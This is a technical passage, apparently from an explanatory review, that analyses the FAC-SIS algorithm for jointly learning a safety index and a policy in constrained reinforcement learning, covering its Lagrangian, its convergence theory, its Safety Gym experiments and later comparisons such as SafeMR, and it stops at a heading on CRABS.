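Minimising the Lagrangian may do no harm when it selects the more rewarding of two feasible indices, but it can also select an infeasible index over a feasible one. Suppose index A is feasible and its best policy has an average return of 10. Index B has no safe action at 1% of the sampled states, where the excess is 0.5, so J = 0.005, but its best policy has an average return of 12. If λ_max is 100, the Lagrangian is −10 for A and 0.5 − 12 = −11.5 for B. Minimising the Lagrangian would therefore select B, whereas minimising J would select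 A. The Lagrangian is lower for A only when λ_max exceeds 400.

Theorem 7 therefore still holds approximately when λ_max is high. Let R be the largest difference in average return between any two policies, and suppose that at least one available index is feasible. An index that minimises the Lagrangian can't do worse than the feasible one, so λ_max·J can't exceed the return it gains, which is at most R. Its loss J is then at most R/λ_max. This bound tightens as λ_max grows, but Ma and colleagues don't include λ_max in their list of settings.

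### What the envelope theorem repairs

In their proof of Theorem 7, Ma and colleagues refer to the envelope theorem, which gives the slope of an optimisation problem's best achievable value as a parameter changes. At an optimum, a small shift in the choice makes no first-order difference to the value, so it is enough to differentiate the objective while holding the choice fixed. *Proof of Envelope Theorem for constrained optimization problems*, an economics course handout, derives the version needed here, in which the slope of the best value equals the partial derivative of the Lagrangian.

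For FAC-SIS, the choices are π* and λ*, and the parameters are the coefficients of φ. The theorem gives

slope of L(π*, λ*, φ) = E[λ*(s) · slope of g in the coefficients]

with the policy and multipliers held fixed. The reward term drops out because φ doesn't appear in it. This is useful, since an algorithm can update the index without working out how the best policy would react to the change.

For the car at k = 1, the multiplier is 1.2 and the braking is 0.6, so the excess changes by −0.6 per unit of k. The formula therefore gives a slope of 1.2 × (−0.6) = −0.72. Direct calculation gives the same result. The car must brake at 0.6/k, so the cost is 0.36/k², and its slope at k = 1 is −0.72.

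But J is zero at k = 1 and on both sides of it, so its slope is zero. All of the −0.72 comes from Δ, which was supposed to be constant. By the envelope theorem, the gradient that FAC-SIS uses is the gradient of the Lagrangian, but this doesn't make the Lagrangian equivalent to J. An update can keep changing an index that is already feasible, because the change allows more reward.

*Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Milgrom and Segal, 2002) shows that the formula holds wherever the best value is differentiable, even if the set of choices has no convenient structure, which helps with neural-network policies. But the best value is not differentiable where a state changes from infeasible to feasible. In the car example, its slope changes abruptly at k = 0.6, where the multiplier drops from λ_max to about 3.3. The formula also requires the optimal policy and multipliers, but a training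 run has only its current approximations to them.

### Two minimisations against one maximisation

With the index free to change, the complete problem is

min over φ, max over λ, min over π of L(π, λ, φ)

The innermost step finds the policy that minimizes L for a given index and penalties. The middle step finds the penalties that maximize this minimum, and the outermost step chooses the index that minimizes the resulting maximum.

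This arrangement needs the limit λ_max. Without it, the middle step would give infinity for every infeasible index, however small the unavoidable violation, so the outermost step would have no useful gradient. With the limit, a small violation gives a lower value than a large one.

Ma and colleagues call this adversarial training, but the index and the policy minimise the same function. Their shared adversary is the set of multipliers, which increase the penalty for each violation. Training can end a violation by changing the policy's action, which changes the next state, or by changing the index's coefficients, which changes the values that φ gives to the current and next states. Either change lowers λ·g.

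The index and the policy both minimise L because the purpose is to find constraints that the agent can meet. If the index maximised L instead, it would move towards constraints the agent can't meet. A drawback of minimising L is that none of its terms reward the index for giving high values to dangerous states. The multipliers don't reward this either, because they only reweight violations at states the agent has already sampled.

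### The training loop

FAC-SIS builds on soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for continuous actions. Soft actor-critic stores past transitions in a replay buffer and trains two kinds of network on them. The actor is the policy, and the critic Q(s, a) estimates the future reward from taking action a in state s. The algorithm also rewards randomness in the policy so that the agent keeps exploring, and a coefficient α sets the weight of this reward.

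FAC-SIS adds the multiplier network and another critic, Qφ(s, a), which estimates the excess g(s, a). The agent can calculate g for the actions it took, because it has observed the states before and after each one. Improving the policy, however, also requires estimating how g would change if the action were slightly different. The agent has no equations of motion to differentiate, so it differentiates Qφ instead. Qφ predicts only one step ahead, whereas the cost critic in *Feasible Actor-Critic* adds up costs far into the future.

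Three updates then share the Lagrangian:

| What changes | Gradient at a sampled state | Direction | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Slope of α·log π − Q(s, a) + λ(s)·Qφ(s, a) in the policy's weights | Down | 3 steps |
| Multiplier network | Qφ(s, a) × slope of λ(s) in the network's weights | Up | 12 steps |
| Index | λ(s) × slope of φ(s′) − max{φ(s) − η, 0} in the index's coefficients | Down | 24 steps |

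The algorithm writes the action as a function of the state, the policy's weights and random noise. It then computes the policy's gradient by multiplying the derivatives of the two critics with respect to the action by the derivative of the action with respect to the weights. This gradient trains the policy almost entirely to increase reward where λ(s) is near zero, and mainly to reduce the excess where λ(s) is large.

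The index's gradient requires no critic because φ is an explicit formula, which the algorithm can differentiate at the two recorded states. The derivation assumes that the next state comes from the current policy, but a replay buffer also contains next states that older policies produced. Ma and colleagues don't discuss this mismatch.

In every 24 gradient steps, the policy changes eight times, the multiplier network twice and the index once. These intervals give the policy time to adapt to the penalties, and the penalties time to adapt to the index, which the paper's convergence theorem also requires. The learning rates start at 0.00003 for the policy, 0.000008 for the index and 0.000005 for the multiplier network. Because the index starts with a higher rate than the multipliers, at first it changes more slowly than they do only because its updates are less frequent. The algorithm also scales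 down any gradient whose length exceeds 1.

These precautions address the multipliers' known tendency to oscillate. A penalty keeps rising until the policy responds, and by then it may be too high. *Feasible Actor-Critic* also used staggered updates, and didn't start training the multiplier network until the estimated cost was near its limit. The paper still listed oscillation and sensitivity to the multiplier updates among the unsolved problems.

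Ma and colleagues write that the approach works with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, not just soft actor-critic, and they later reimplemented it with proximal policy optimisation. The approach does need the quantities in the index, which are distance and its rate of change. They explain that the robot's simulated sensors provide enough information to compute both, while their released code uses a modified simulator to estimate them.

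### One index update for the braking car

The index itself is not a neural network. In the Safety Gym experiments, FAC-SIS uses the same form as the implicit safe set algorithm and tunes only the three coefficients σ, n and k:

φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − k·d′

With n = 1 and d_min = 0.5, this becomes the car's index, since d′ is minus the closing speed.

Take the car at d = 0.8 and v = 1, with k = 0.5, σ = 0 and η = 0, and let it brake fully for one step of 0.1 seconds. At the start,

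φ = 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.5·1 = 0.2

During the step, the speed falls to 0.9 and the car travels 0.095 metres, which leaves a gap of 0.705 metres. The index is now

φ = 0.5 − 0.705 + 0.5·0.9 = 0.245

The constraint allows at most 0.2, so the excess is 0.045. Weaker braking would make the excess larger, so no action meets the constraint here. The gradient for the multiplier λ is positive, so λ rises each time the algorithm samples this state.

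To update k, we write the excess as a function of k. The decrease in distance adds 0.095 to φ and the decrease in speed subtracts 0.1·k, so the excess is 0.095 − 0.1·k, with a slope of −0.1. The index's gradient is λ times this slope, so gradient descent raises k. With λ = 10 and a learning rate of 0.1, which is far larger than would be used in practice, k rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the excess falls from 0.045 to 0.035.

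The update leaves σ unchanged, because σ adds the same amount to φ before and after the step and so cancels out. If n is also trained, the slope of the excess with respect to n is about 0.068, so the same update would lower n slightly. In their appendix, Ma and colleagues differentiate this term with respect to distance instead of n, and their formula would give zero here.

Raising k is the right correction here. This state is inevitably unsafe whatever the index is, but a higher k also raises φ at states where braking can still help. At d = 1 and v = 1, φ rises from 0 to 0.1, so the state is no longer certified, and a car approaching at full speed has to start slowing earlier. When a violation occurs at a state inside the certified set, however, the same rule can lower k, which weakens the index.

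If the algorithm used only the state at 0.8 metres and kept n at 1, repeated updates would bring the excess to zero at k = 0.95. This is slightly below the value of 1 required in continuous time, because the car's average speed over the braking step is 0.95 metres per second.

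## Does the joint training converge, and to what?

Ma and colleagues prove in Theorem 10 that, as the number of FAC-SIS updates goes to infinity, the index's coefficients converge with probability 1 to those of a locally optimal index, and the policy and multipliers converge to values that are locally optimal for that index. "Locally optimal" means that no small change would improve the objective, although a large change might. The abstract calls these optima "the optimal safe policies and valid safety certificates", which is more than the theorem establishes.

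### What the theorem assumes

The theorem and its proof rely on five assumptions:

1. All three learning rates shrink towards zero. Each has an infinite sum over all updates, but the sum of its squares is finite. The multipliers' rate becomes negligible next to the policy's, and the index's rate becomes negligible next to the multipliers'.
2. The algorithm clips gradients to a maximum length of 1.
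3. States and actions come from closed and bounded sets.
4. The networks are smooth, so their gradients can't change abruptly.
5. The critics are fully trained at every step.

For example, the rates t^(−0.6), t^(−0.8) and t^(−1) at update t meet the first assumption. Their sums are infinite, so the parameters can move as far as they need to, and the sums of their squares are finite, so random sampling errors average out. After a million updates, the multipliers' rate would be about a sixteenth of the policy's.

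Ma and colleagues justify the fifth assumption by arguing that a critic's error is a fixed bias, which doesn't prevent convergence if it is bounded. But a bias can change what training converges to. If the critic Qφ underestimates the excess by 0.05 at some state, the multiplier there stops rising while the true excess is still 0.05, and the policy keeps violating the constraint.

### Three speeds instead of three nested loops

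Solving the problem min over φ, max over λ, min over π literally would require nested loops, with a policy trained to completion for every set of multipliers. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how different learning rates avoid this. The outer loop runs continuously, but so slowly that the inner loop has nearly finished adapting at every moment. *N-Timescale Stochastic Approximation* (Deb and Bhatnagar, 2021) calls the slow variable "quasi-static" relative to the fast one, and the fast one "equilibrated" relative to the slow one.

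The braking car from the previous section shows the three levels. It is closing at 0.6 metres per second, and the policy chooses the braking b that minimises b² + λ·(0.6 − k·b).

- The policy adapts fastest. While λ and k barely move, b settles at λk/2.
- The multiplier comes next. With b at λk/2, the excess is 0.6 − λk²/2, so λ settles at 1.2/k². The car then brakes at 0.6/k and the excess is zero.
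- The index adapts last. With the other two settled, the Lagrangian is 0.36/k², and gradient descent raises k.

In this one-state example, k doesn't converge because 0.36/k² keeps falling as k grows, so there is no locally optimal index. The theorem presupposes that an optimum exists, but its stated assumptions don't guarantee one. In a full task, violations inside the certified set can push k back down, which may create an optimum.

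In their proof, Ma and colleagues treat each level's updates as a noisy version of a smooth motion that follows the gradient. They then look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling along this motion until it reaches its minimum at the optimum. For the policy, this quantity is the amount by which the Lagrangian exceeds its local minimum. For the multipliers and the index, they must also account for the faster variables not having fully adapted. They conclude that the multipliers and the index converge if they start inside some ball around the optimum. They leave this condition out of the theorem statement and don't estimate the size of the ball.

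### Gaps in the argument

Ma and colleagues base the multi-timescale step on a theorem in Vivek Borkar's 2009 textbook on stochastic approximation. According to Deb and Bhatnagar, the chapter containing that theorem covers two timescales and assumes that each level has a globally stable equilibrium, a point the variables converge to from any starting value. Deb and Bhatnagar give what they describe as the first sufficient conditions for stability and convergence with any number of timescales. For three timescales, every level must have a unique globally stable equilibrium, and the equilibrium of the faster variables must not jump when a slower variable changes slightly.

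A neural-network policy can have many local optima, so it is unlikely to have a unique equilibrium. The second condition fails even for the car, because its multiplier drops abruptly from λ_max as k rises past 0.6. The drop occurs exactly where the index changes from infeasible to feasible, which is the change training is supposed to produce.

The classical theory also needs the parameters to stay bounded. Clipping the gradients does not guarantee this, although Ma and colleagues write that it removes the need to confine the policy's weights to a bounded set. Clipping limits only the length of each step, and because the learning rates have an infinite sum, many short steps can still add up to any distance. The car's k grows without limit even with clipped gradients.

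Another gap concerns the multiplier network. According to the proof, if the policy broke the constraint at any state with a safe action, the multiplier network's gradient would not be zero, so training would not have converged. This would be true if each state had a separate multiplier, but in a network, states share weights and the gradient averages over them. In the extreme case where the network gives every state the same multiplier, an excess of 0.1 at one state cancels an excess of −0.1 at another equally common state, and training stops with the violation still there. A flexible network makes such cancellation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

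Borkar's original 1997 result also assumed independent random errors, whereas a reinforcement learning agent's next state depends on its current one. Mahadevan and colleagues extend the theory to this kind of dependence, but only for two timescales rather than three, and their result still requires unique globally stable equilibria.

Because of these gaps, Theorem 10 is better read as an explanation of why FAC-SIS might converge than as a guarantee that it will with neural networks.

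### What convergence would establish

If training converges as the theorem describes, the policy and multipliers are at a local saddle point of the Lagrangian for the final index. No small change to the index's coefficients would then lower the Lagrangian once the policy and multipliers had adapted to it.

Convergence doesn't imply zero violation. The saddle-point argument covers only states that have a safe action, and a locally optimal index may leave some states without one. The theorem would also apply to a machine for which no choice of σ, n and k is feasible. Training would then converge to coefficients that are better than nearby values but still infeasible.

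Convergence also doesn't guarantee feasibility at states that the agent doesn't visit. If the car never exceeds 0.5 metres per second during training, k = 0.5 is feasible at every state it visits, but not at 1 metre per second.

Convergence does not ensure a valid certificate, because the objective does not test whether the certified set contains unsafe states. The theorem also describes only the limit of training. It does not say how many updates the policy needs to get close to that limit, and it does not rule out crashes during training.

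### The published learning rates

We can compare the first assumption with the settings that Ma and colleagues list. From the starting values given in the previous section, the policy's and the index's learning rates both fall linearly to 0.000001, while the multipliers' stays constant. Dividing each learning rate by its update interval gives a rough speed per gradient step:

| Point in training | Policy | Multipliers | Index | Policy ÷ multipliers | Multipliers ÷ index |
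|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 24 | 1.25 |
| Halfway | 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 12 | 2.2 |
| End | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.8 | 10 |

The theory requires both learning-rate ratios to grow without limit. The ratio of the multipliers' rate to the index's does grow, but it starts at only 1.25, so at first the index changes nearly as fast as the multipliers that are supposed to have adapted to it. The initial index may be poor, and its first corrections depend on multipliers that haven't yet adapted to it.

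The ratio of the policy's learning rate to the multipliers' falls during training, whereas the theorem requires it to grow. The policy's rate starts 24 times as high as the multipliers' and ends lower, although it drops below theirs only in about the last 1% of training. None of the rates approaches zero, so if training continued at the final rates, sampling errors would keep all three sets of parameters moving. These schedules don't resemble the ones in the theorem, although no finite run can strictly meet or break a condition about infinitely many updates.

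The comparison is only a rough guide, because FAC-SIS uses the Adam optimiser, whereas the theorem covers plain gradient descent with clipping. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so the learning rate doesn't directly determine how fast the parameters change. The index also has three coefficients, while the policy network has 65,536 weights between its two hidden layers alone, and equal steps in the two sets of parameters can have very different effects on behaviour.

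### How much separation do min-max problems need?

Research on gradient descent-ascent, which lowers a function f(x, y) in x while raising it in y, helps show whether such ratios matter. The simplest example of failure is f = xy, which has a saddle point at (0, 0). With infinitesimal steps, x and y circle this point forever, and with steps of size 0.1, their distance from it grows by about 0.5% per step. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, note that, in general, equal step sizes can lead to cycles or divergence.

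A Lagrangian contains a similar product, λ multiplied by the excess. For the car with k fixed, the braking cost b² damps the cycle, so b and λ converge. If the cost were proportional to b instead, b and λ would circle as x and y do, as long as neither reached its limit.

Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, work out how much faster y must move. Their answer depends on a condition number κ, roughly the largest curvature of the problem divided by its smallest curvature in y. Near a solution, a step-size ratio proportional to κ is sufficient, and some functions need a ratio above κ. Their hard case, with κ = 10, is

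f(x, y) = −y²/2 + 10xy − 5x²

For a fixed y, the term −5x² makes descent push x away from the solution at zero. The function becomes 45x², which has its minimum at zero, only when y has adapted to 10x. If y moves at most 10 times as fast as x, the method fails to converge from some nearby starting points, however small the steps. Lin and colleagues' earlier guarantee used a ratio proportional to κ², which here would be 100.

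In FAC-SIS, the index corresponds to x and the multipliers to y, assuming the policy has adapted. In Li and colleagues' worst case, a ratio of 1.25 would be too low even for κ = 2. Ma and colleagues don't estimate κ, and their problem may be easier than the worst case. For the car, the curvature in λ is k²/2, because the policy brakes harder as λ rises. Once the car is braking fully, it can't respond to a higher λ, so the curvature is zero and the theory gives no finite ratio. At such states, only the cap λ_max limits the multiplier.

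The order of the players also affects what counts as a solution. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, define a local minimax point for problems in which x moves first and y responds. At such a point, y is a local maximum for the current x, and x is a local minimum once y can respond nearby. This definition fits a safety index that changes first and multipliers that react to it. As the ratio of y's speed to x's goes to infinity, the stable limits of gradient descent-ascent are exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. But Jin and colleagues construct a smooth function that has no local minimax point on a bounded region.

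Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, show that each strict local minimax point is stable above some finite ratio of learning rates. Other stationary points become unstable when the ratio is high enough. This supports the basic design of FAC-SIS, since a fixed ratio can be enough for a two-player adversarial problem. However, the threshold depends on the point, so a designer can't calculate it before training has found that point.

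These results only describe what happens near a solution. Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, shows that convergence can fail further away. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition requires the gradient to be large wherever a function is far above its minimum, which guarantees convergence in ordinary minimisation. Mourrat constructs a function that meets the condition in both variables and has a single saddle point, yet from some starting points gradient descent-ascent circles that point forever. The method does converge if it starts close enough to the saddle, and earlier work proved convergence when one variable moves sufficiently faster than the other. The starting ball and the separation of speeds in Ma and colleagues' proof are therefore substantive conditions.

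Training may also settle somewhere that isn't a solution. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) find in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* that common methods can be drawn into regions that contain no stationary point. Averages over a run can look steady in such a region, so a flat learning curve is weak evidence that FAC-SIS has reached the kind of point that Theorem 10 describes.

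### Newer results for constrained reinforcement learning

Guarantees for the final policy are hard to obtain even when the constraints are fixed in advance. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies primal-dual methods, which update a policy and its multipliers together. Earlier guarantees mostly apply to a mixture policy, which picks at random from all the policies that training produced. The mixture meets the constraints on average, but any single policy in it may violate them badly, so such a guarantee would be little use for a constraint that must hold at every state.

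Lu and colleagues prove convergence for the final policy by adding two stabilising terms. One rewards randomness in the policy, as FAC-SIS also does through soft actor-critic. The other, which FAC-SIS lacks, shrinks each multiplier slightly at every update. In the car example with k = 1, shrinkage at a strength of 0.1 would make λ settle at 1 instead of 1.2. The car would then brake at 0.5 and leave an excess of 0.1, so shrinkage adds stability but causes a small violation, which weaker shrinkage would reduce. On a test problem with only two actions, a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating, while one of Lu and colleagues' methods converged to zero violation.

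The paper's fastest method that takes one policy step per multiplier update needs roughly 1/ε^3.5 steps, up to a constant factor, where ε is the permitted error in both reward and constraints. Halving the error therefore takes about 11 times as many steps. A version that optimizes the policy almost fully before each multiplier update needs only about 4 times as many updates to halve the error.

The theory for three speeds is less developed. *Finite-time analysis of Multi-timescale Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2026) bounds the error of a three-timescale method after T steps at roughly T^(−0.4), so reducing the bound tenfold takes about 300 times as many steps. That method minimises a function with no adversary, and the bound only measures how close the method gets to a stationary point. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) lists constrained reinforcement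 learning among the fields that use several timescales, and says that a sharp, unified theory of how multi-timescale methods behave in finite time is still incomplete.

None of these results covers FAC-SIS. Lu and colleagues assume a fixed, finite set of limits on expected totals, and policies that are either tables or simple functions of chosen features. FAC-SIS has a neural-network policy and one constraint for every state, and each update of the index changes those constraints. A designer could keep the constraints from changing late in training by freezing the index and training only the policy and multipliers from then on. That would make the final stage an ordinary constrained problem, but it would leave any remaining faults in the index uncorrected.

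## What did the experiments with a jointly learned index show?

Ma and colleagues tested FAC-SIS mainly on Safety Gym benchmark tasks. In Goal tasks the robot drives to a target, and in Push tasks it pushes a box to one. Some obstacles are hazards, marked areas that the robot can drive through but should avoid, and others are solid pillars. Researchers still use the benchmark's successor, Safety Gymnasium, for example in *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (2026).

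### Six Safety Gym environments

The experiments covered six environments that differed in task and in the type and size of obstacles. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the researchers trained each method five times with different random seeds. They compared FAC-SIS with two groups of methods.

The first group consisted of three standard constrained algorithms, CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. All three limit the expected total cost, and Ma and colleagues set that limit to zero. The second group used the same learner as FAC-SIS but kept the index fixed. One version used distance alone, and another used a handcrafted index whose coefficients the researchers chose from experience. For the feasibility tests, they added a third fixed index, which Zhao and colleagues had already verified with their analytic rule. The second group is the more informative comparison because it differed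 from FAC-SIS only in the index and whether training could update it.

FAC-SIS was the only method in the main comparison that reached zero violations in every environment. The distance-only index was the least safe, which fits the argument that distance reacts too late to the robot's actions. In the two environments in the appendix, FAC-SIS also earned more reward than the handcrafted index. On the Goal tasks, however, it earned somewhat less reward than methods that kept entering hazards or hitting pillars. Ma and colleagues plot these returns but don't tabulate them.

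"Zero violation" describes the policy after training has converged, not the robot's behaviour while it learns. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which has some of the same authors, makes the same point about such Lagrangian methods in general. The preprint of the FAC-SIS paper calls the resulting policies "provably safe", while the published abstract calls them "solidly safe". "Solidly safe" fits the evidence better, because a run of episodes without a violation doesn't prove that a policy is safe.

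The failures of the three standard algorithms are weaker evidence than they look. Ma and colleagues based these baselines on the code released with Safety Gym. The developers of FSRL, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, write that CPO fails to satisfy its constraints in that code, and that papers that use it may report the same failure. They found that CPO was safe in most tasks when it had suitable settings and a better implementation. FAC-SIS also learned from a more informative signal than the standard algorithms, which receive a cost only when a violation occurs.

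### Could the robot always satisfy its own index?

A robot can avoid every obstacle and still break the safe action constraint, so Ma and colleagues counted these breaches separately from collisions. Breaches per episode fell to nearly zero with the learned and verified indices, but continued with the distance-only and handcrafted indices even after the policy had converged. Because the policy could learn to satisfy the constraint with the verified index, the researchers attribute the remaining breaches to the other two indices rather than to the policy's training.

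They then built a smaller environment in which they could search for infeasible states directly. A point robot that can accelerate and turn has to reach a goal at (0, 5). It starts 0.5 to 1.5 metres below the origin, and a hazard with a radius of 0.5 metres lies near the origin, roughly between the robot and the goal. The reward favours a speed that would take the robot to the goal in five seconds.

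To find the infeasible states, the researchers divided the states and actions into a fine grid and tried every action in every state. Under three different sets of starting positions, the infeasible states hardly overlapped with the states that the robot visited. The researchers compared the two groups only by distance and closing speed, which can overstate the overlap because states that match on both may still differ in another respect, such as heading. The grid can also lead them to understate the overlap, since it can miss infeasible states that lie between its points.

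Finally, they simulated 100 trajectories for each index. A trajectory counted as a success if the robot never entered the hazard or reached an infeasible state.

| Index | Success | Entered the hazard | Reached an infeasible state | Average tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0% | 100% | 100% | – |
| Handcrafted | 70% | 0% | 30% | 3.528 |
| Initial, before training | 85% | 0% | 15% | 2.974 |
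| Learned by FAC-SIS | 99% | 0% | 1% | 3.378 |
| Verified offline | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.456 |

Every index except the distance-only one kept the robot out of the hazard in all 100 trajectories, even the handcrafted index, which had a 70% success rate. The test therefore showed that training made the index feasible more often, but it could not show that training prevented any collisions. Zero collisions in 100 trajectories is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

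The rise from 85% to 99% is too large to be due to chance. The difference between 99% and 100% is a single trajectory, so the test can't distinguish the learned index from the verified one. Ma and colleagues suggest that the one failure occurred because the states in this environment differed from those in the training environments. If so, the failure illustrates the limit discussed earlier, that training checks feasibility only in states the agent has visited.

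Tracking error measures how closely the robot followed its desired heading and speed. Ma and colleagues point out that this error was about 2% lower with the learned index than with the verified one. But training raised the error 14% above that of the initial index, so tracking got worse as feasibility improved. The table doesn't show how much these averages vary between trajectories.

### The coefficients that training found

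FAC-SIS learned k = 0.7821, σ = 0.0958 and n = 1.149. The last three columns below apply the formula for φ with these values to a hypothetical robot that must stay at least 0.5 metres from an obstacle and has a top closing speed of 1 metre per second. They give the smallest gap that the index certifies when the robot is at rest and when it is approaching at top speed, and the deceleration it needs in the second case to keep φ from rising.

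| Index | k | σ | n | Gap at rest (m) | Gap at top speed (m) | Deceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None is enough |
| Handcrafted | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.74 | 1.24 | 2.49 |
| Learned | 0.78 | 0.096 | 1.15 | 0.59 | 1.28 | 1.52 |
| Verified | 1 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.54 | 1.14 | 2.27 |

The handcrafted and verified indices differ only in σ, but the handcrafted one left the robot with no safe action in 30% of trajectories, and the verified one in none. σ affects feasibility when n = 2 but not when n = 1. The term d² changes at a rate of 2·d times the closing speed, so it changes faster when the robot is further away. A larger σ makes φ reach zero further from the obstacle, where the robot has to brake harder to keep φ at zero. A robot that can brake at 2.3 m/s² could satisfy the verified index but not the handcrafted one. Adding a safety margin can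 therefore make an index infeasible, which is hard to foresee when choosing the coefficients by hand.

The learned index requires the least braking of the three because its n is close to 1. It also requires larger gaps than the verified index, both at rest and at top speed. These larger gaps don't fit Ma and colleagues' explanation for its lower tracking error, which is that the learned index is less conservative because it only has to be feasible in the region the agent sampled.

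During training, k and σ both fell, but σ stayed positive. A negative σ could have broken containment. At exactly 0.5 metres, the learned index certifies the robot only if the gap is growing by at least 0.12 metres per second, so the learned coefficients pass this containment check.

### Was the handcrafted index the starting point?

Ma and colleagues write in the main text that they used the handcrafted index as the initial one. However, the results of the 100-trajectory test list the two in separate columns, with success rates of 85% and 70%. If they were the same index under the same conditions, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

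The initial and handcrafted indices were probably different in that test. The statement in the main text comes from another experiment, the comparison with reachability analysis described below, and the released code lets the user change the initial index. The fall in k and σ doesn't show whether the two indices were the same, because the learned values are below the handcrafted ones but would also be below many other starting values. The table of coefficients has no row for the initial index. The rise from 85% to 99% is therefore a safer measure of what training achieved in this test than the larger rise from 70%.

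### Comparison with the largest possible safe set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis is a numerical method that can compute the largest set of states from which a robot can stay safe forever. It needs the equations of motion, and the computation required grows steeply with the number of state variables, but it provides a reference answer for small problems. Ma and colleagues call this largest set the avoidable set and compared it with the certified sets of the handcrafted and learned indices. They compared the sets on three two-dimensional slices of the state space, each with a different heading for the robot.

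On these slices, the handcrafted index certified some inevitably unsafe states, while the learned index certified none. The handcrafted index could still have no collisions in the 100 trajectories if none of them passed through the wrongly certified states.

The learned set was also smaller than the avoidable set, so it ruled out some states from which the robot could have stayed safe. The researchers say this is because a formula with three coefficients can't reproduce the exact shape of the avoidable set, and because training also optimises for reward, which may favour a smaller set.

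An index can lie inside the avoidable set and still be infeasible, as the braking car with k = 0.5 showed. The slices are therefore evidence only about containment, while the grid search and the 100 trajectories provide the evidence about feasibility.

The comparison is also purely visual. Ma and colleagues don't report what share of the avoidable set the learned index covers, and the slices wouldn't show an error at any other heading. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) measures such errors by having each method classify starting states as safe or unsafe, then scoring its precision, its coverage and how often it passes unsafe states as safe. Similar scores would show how much of the avoidable set FAC-SIS leaves out.

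### Later comparisons

*Synthesize Efficient Safety Certificates for Learning-Based Safe Control using Magnitude Regularization* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, September 2022) used FAC-SIS as a baseline under the name JointSIS. Three of the paper's five authors had also worked on FAC-SIS, so this isn't an independent replication.

They accept that FAC-SIS is safe but argue that its index is more cautious than it has to be. Their algorithm, SafeMR, adds a penalty to the index's loss:

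a·(σ + d_min)ⁿ + b·k

The constants a and b are positive, so the penalty pushes all three coefficients down unless a higher value is needed to prevent violations. SafeMR also uses (σ + d_min)ⁿ in its index in place of σ + d_minⁿ.

The researchers tested it in four Safety Gym environments with five seeds each. FAC-SIS again reached zero violations, and so did the handcrafted index in some environments. Zheng and colleagues compare SafeMR's return with that of the best safe baseline, which was not always FAC-SIS:

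| Environment | SafeMR | Best safe baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillars, size 0.15, Goal | 10.034 | 9.286 | 8.1% |
| Pillars, size 0.30, Goal | 8.802 | 6.921 | 27.2% |
| Hazards, size 0.15, Push | 1.639 | 1.020 | 60.7% |
| Hazards, size 0.30, Push | 1.203 | 0.871 | 38.1% |

The paper gives the first improvement as 10.2%, but it is 8.1% when calculated from the two returns beside it. FAC-SIS was one of the safe baselines, so its return can't have been higher than the one in the third column. Zheng and colleagues report that the unsafe methods earned more than SafeMR. If that holds in each environment, FAC-SIS earned at least 7% less than the unsafe methods on the first Goal task and at least 21% less on the second.

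Reward has some influence on the index in FAC-SIS, although Zheng and colleagues argue that it has none, since φ appears only in the constraints. The multipliers push the index towards constraints that reduce the policy's reward less. But SafeMR found safe policies with higher returns, so this push was too weak to lead FAC-SIS to the best index available.

On the first Goal task, Zheng and colleagues ran SafeMR with three settings of a and b. It learned values of n between 1.98 and 2.19 and of k between 0.75 and 0.88, and they report that all three indices satisfy Zhao and colleagues' analytic rule. FAC-SIS had learned an n of 1.15, so training can produce quite different coefficients that all appear to work. In a task where one aircraft has to avoid another, SafeMR classed fewer states as unsafe than FAC-SIS did but still included all the truly unsafe ones, some of which the handcrafted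 index missed.

Comparisons in two other papers don't test FAC-SIS, though they are easy to mistake for tests of it. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* includes safety-index baselines, but with hand-set coefficients. In its Safety Gym experiments, these baselines' violations fluctuated near zero without settling there, and in another task a simulated quadrotor flew above its altitude limit. These results are evidence against choosing coefficients by hand, but they don't show that learning them works better. The Feasible Actor-Critic baseline in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) limits the cumulative cost and has no safety index.

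Ma and colleagues report that their version of FAC-SIS with proximal policy optimisation gave different results only early in training. This suggests that the outcome doesn't depend on soft actor-critic, but harder conditions remain untested. All these experiments used simulated robots, the theory behind them assumes deterministic dynamics, and training only had to find three coefficients in a formula that Zhao and colleagues had already shown could work. Ma and colleagues, and later Zheng and colleagues, left neural-network indices to future work.

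## How can training search for states where the certificate fails?

FAC-SIS tests its index only at states the agent happens to reach, and it averages the violations it finds there. A rare state adds little to that average, and a state the agent never visits adds nothing. Other methods look for bad states on purpose. They also solve a min-max problem, but the inner player chooses a state instead of raising penalties:

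min over h, max over certified states s, of the violation at s

The outer player changes the barrier function h to reduce the worst violation, and the inner player then searches for the new worst state. If the maximum violation falls to zero or below, no counterexample remains.

### CRABS and its three requirements

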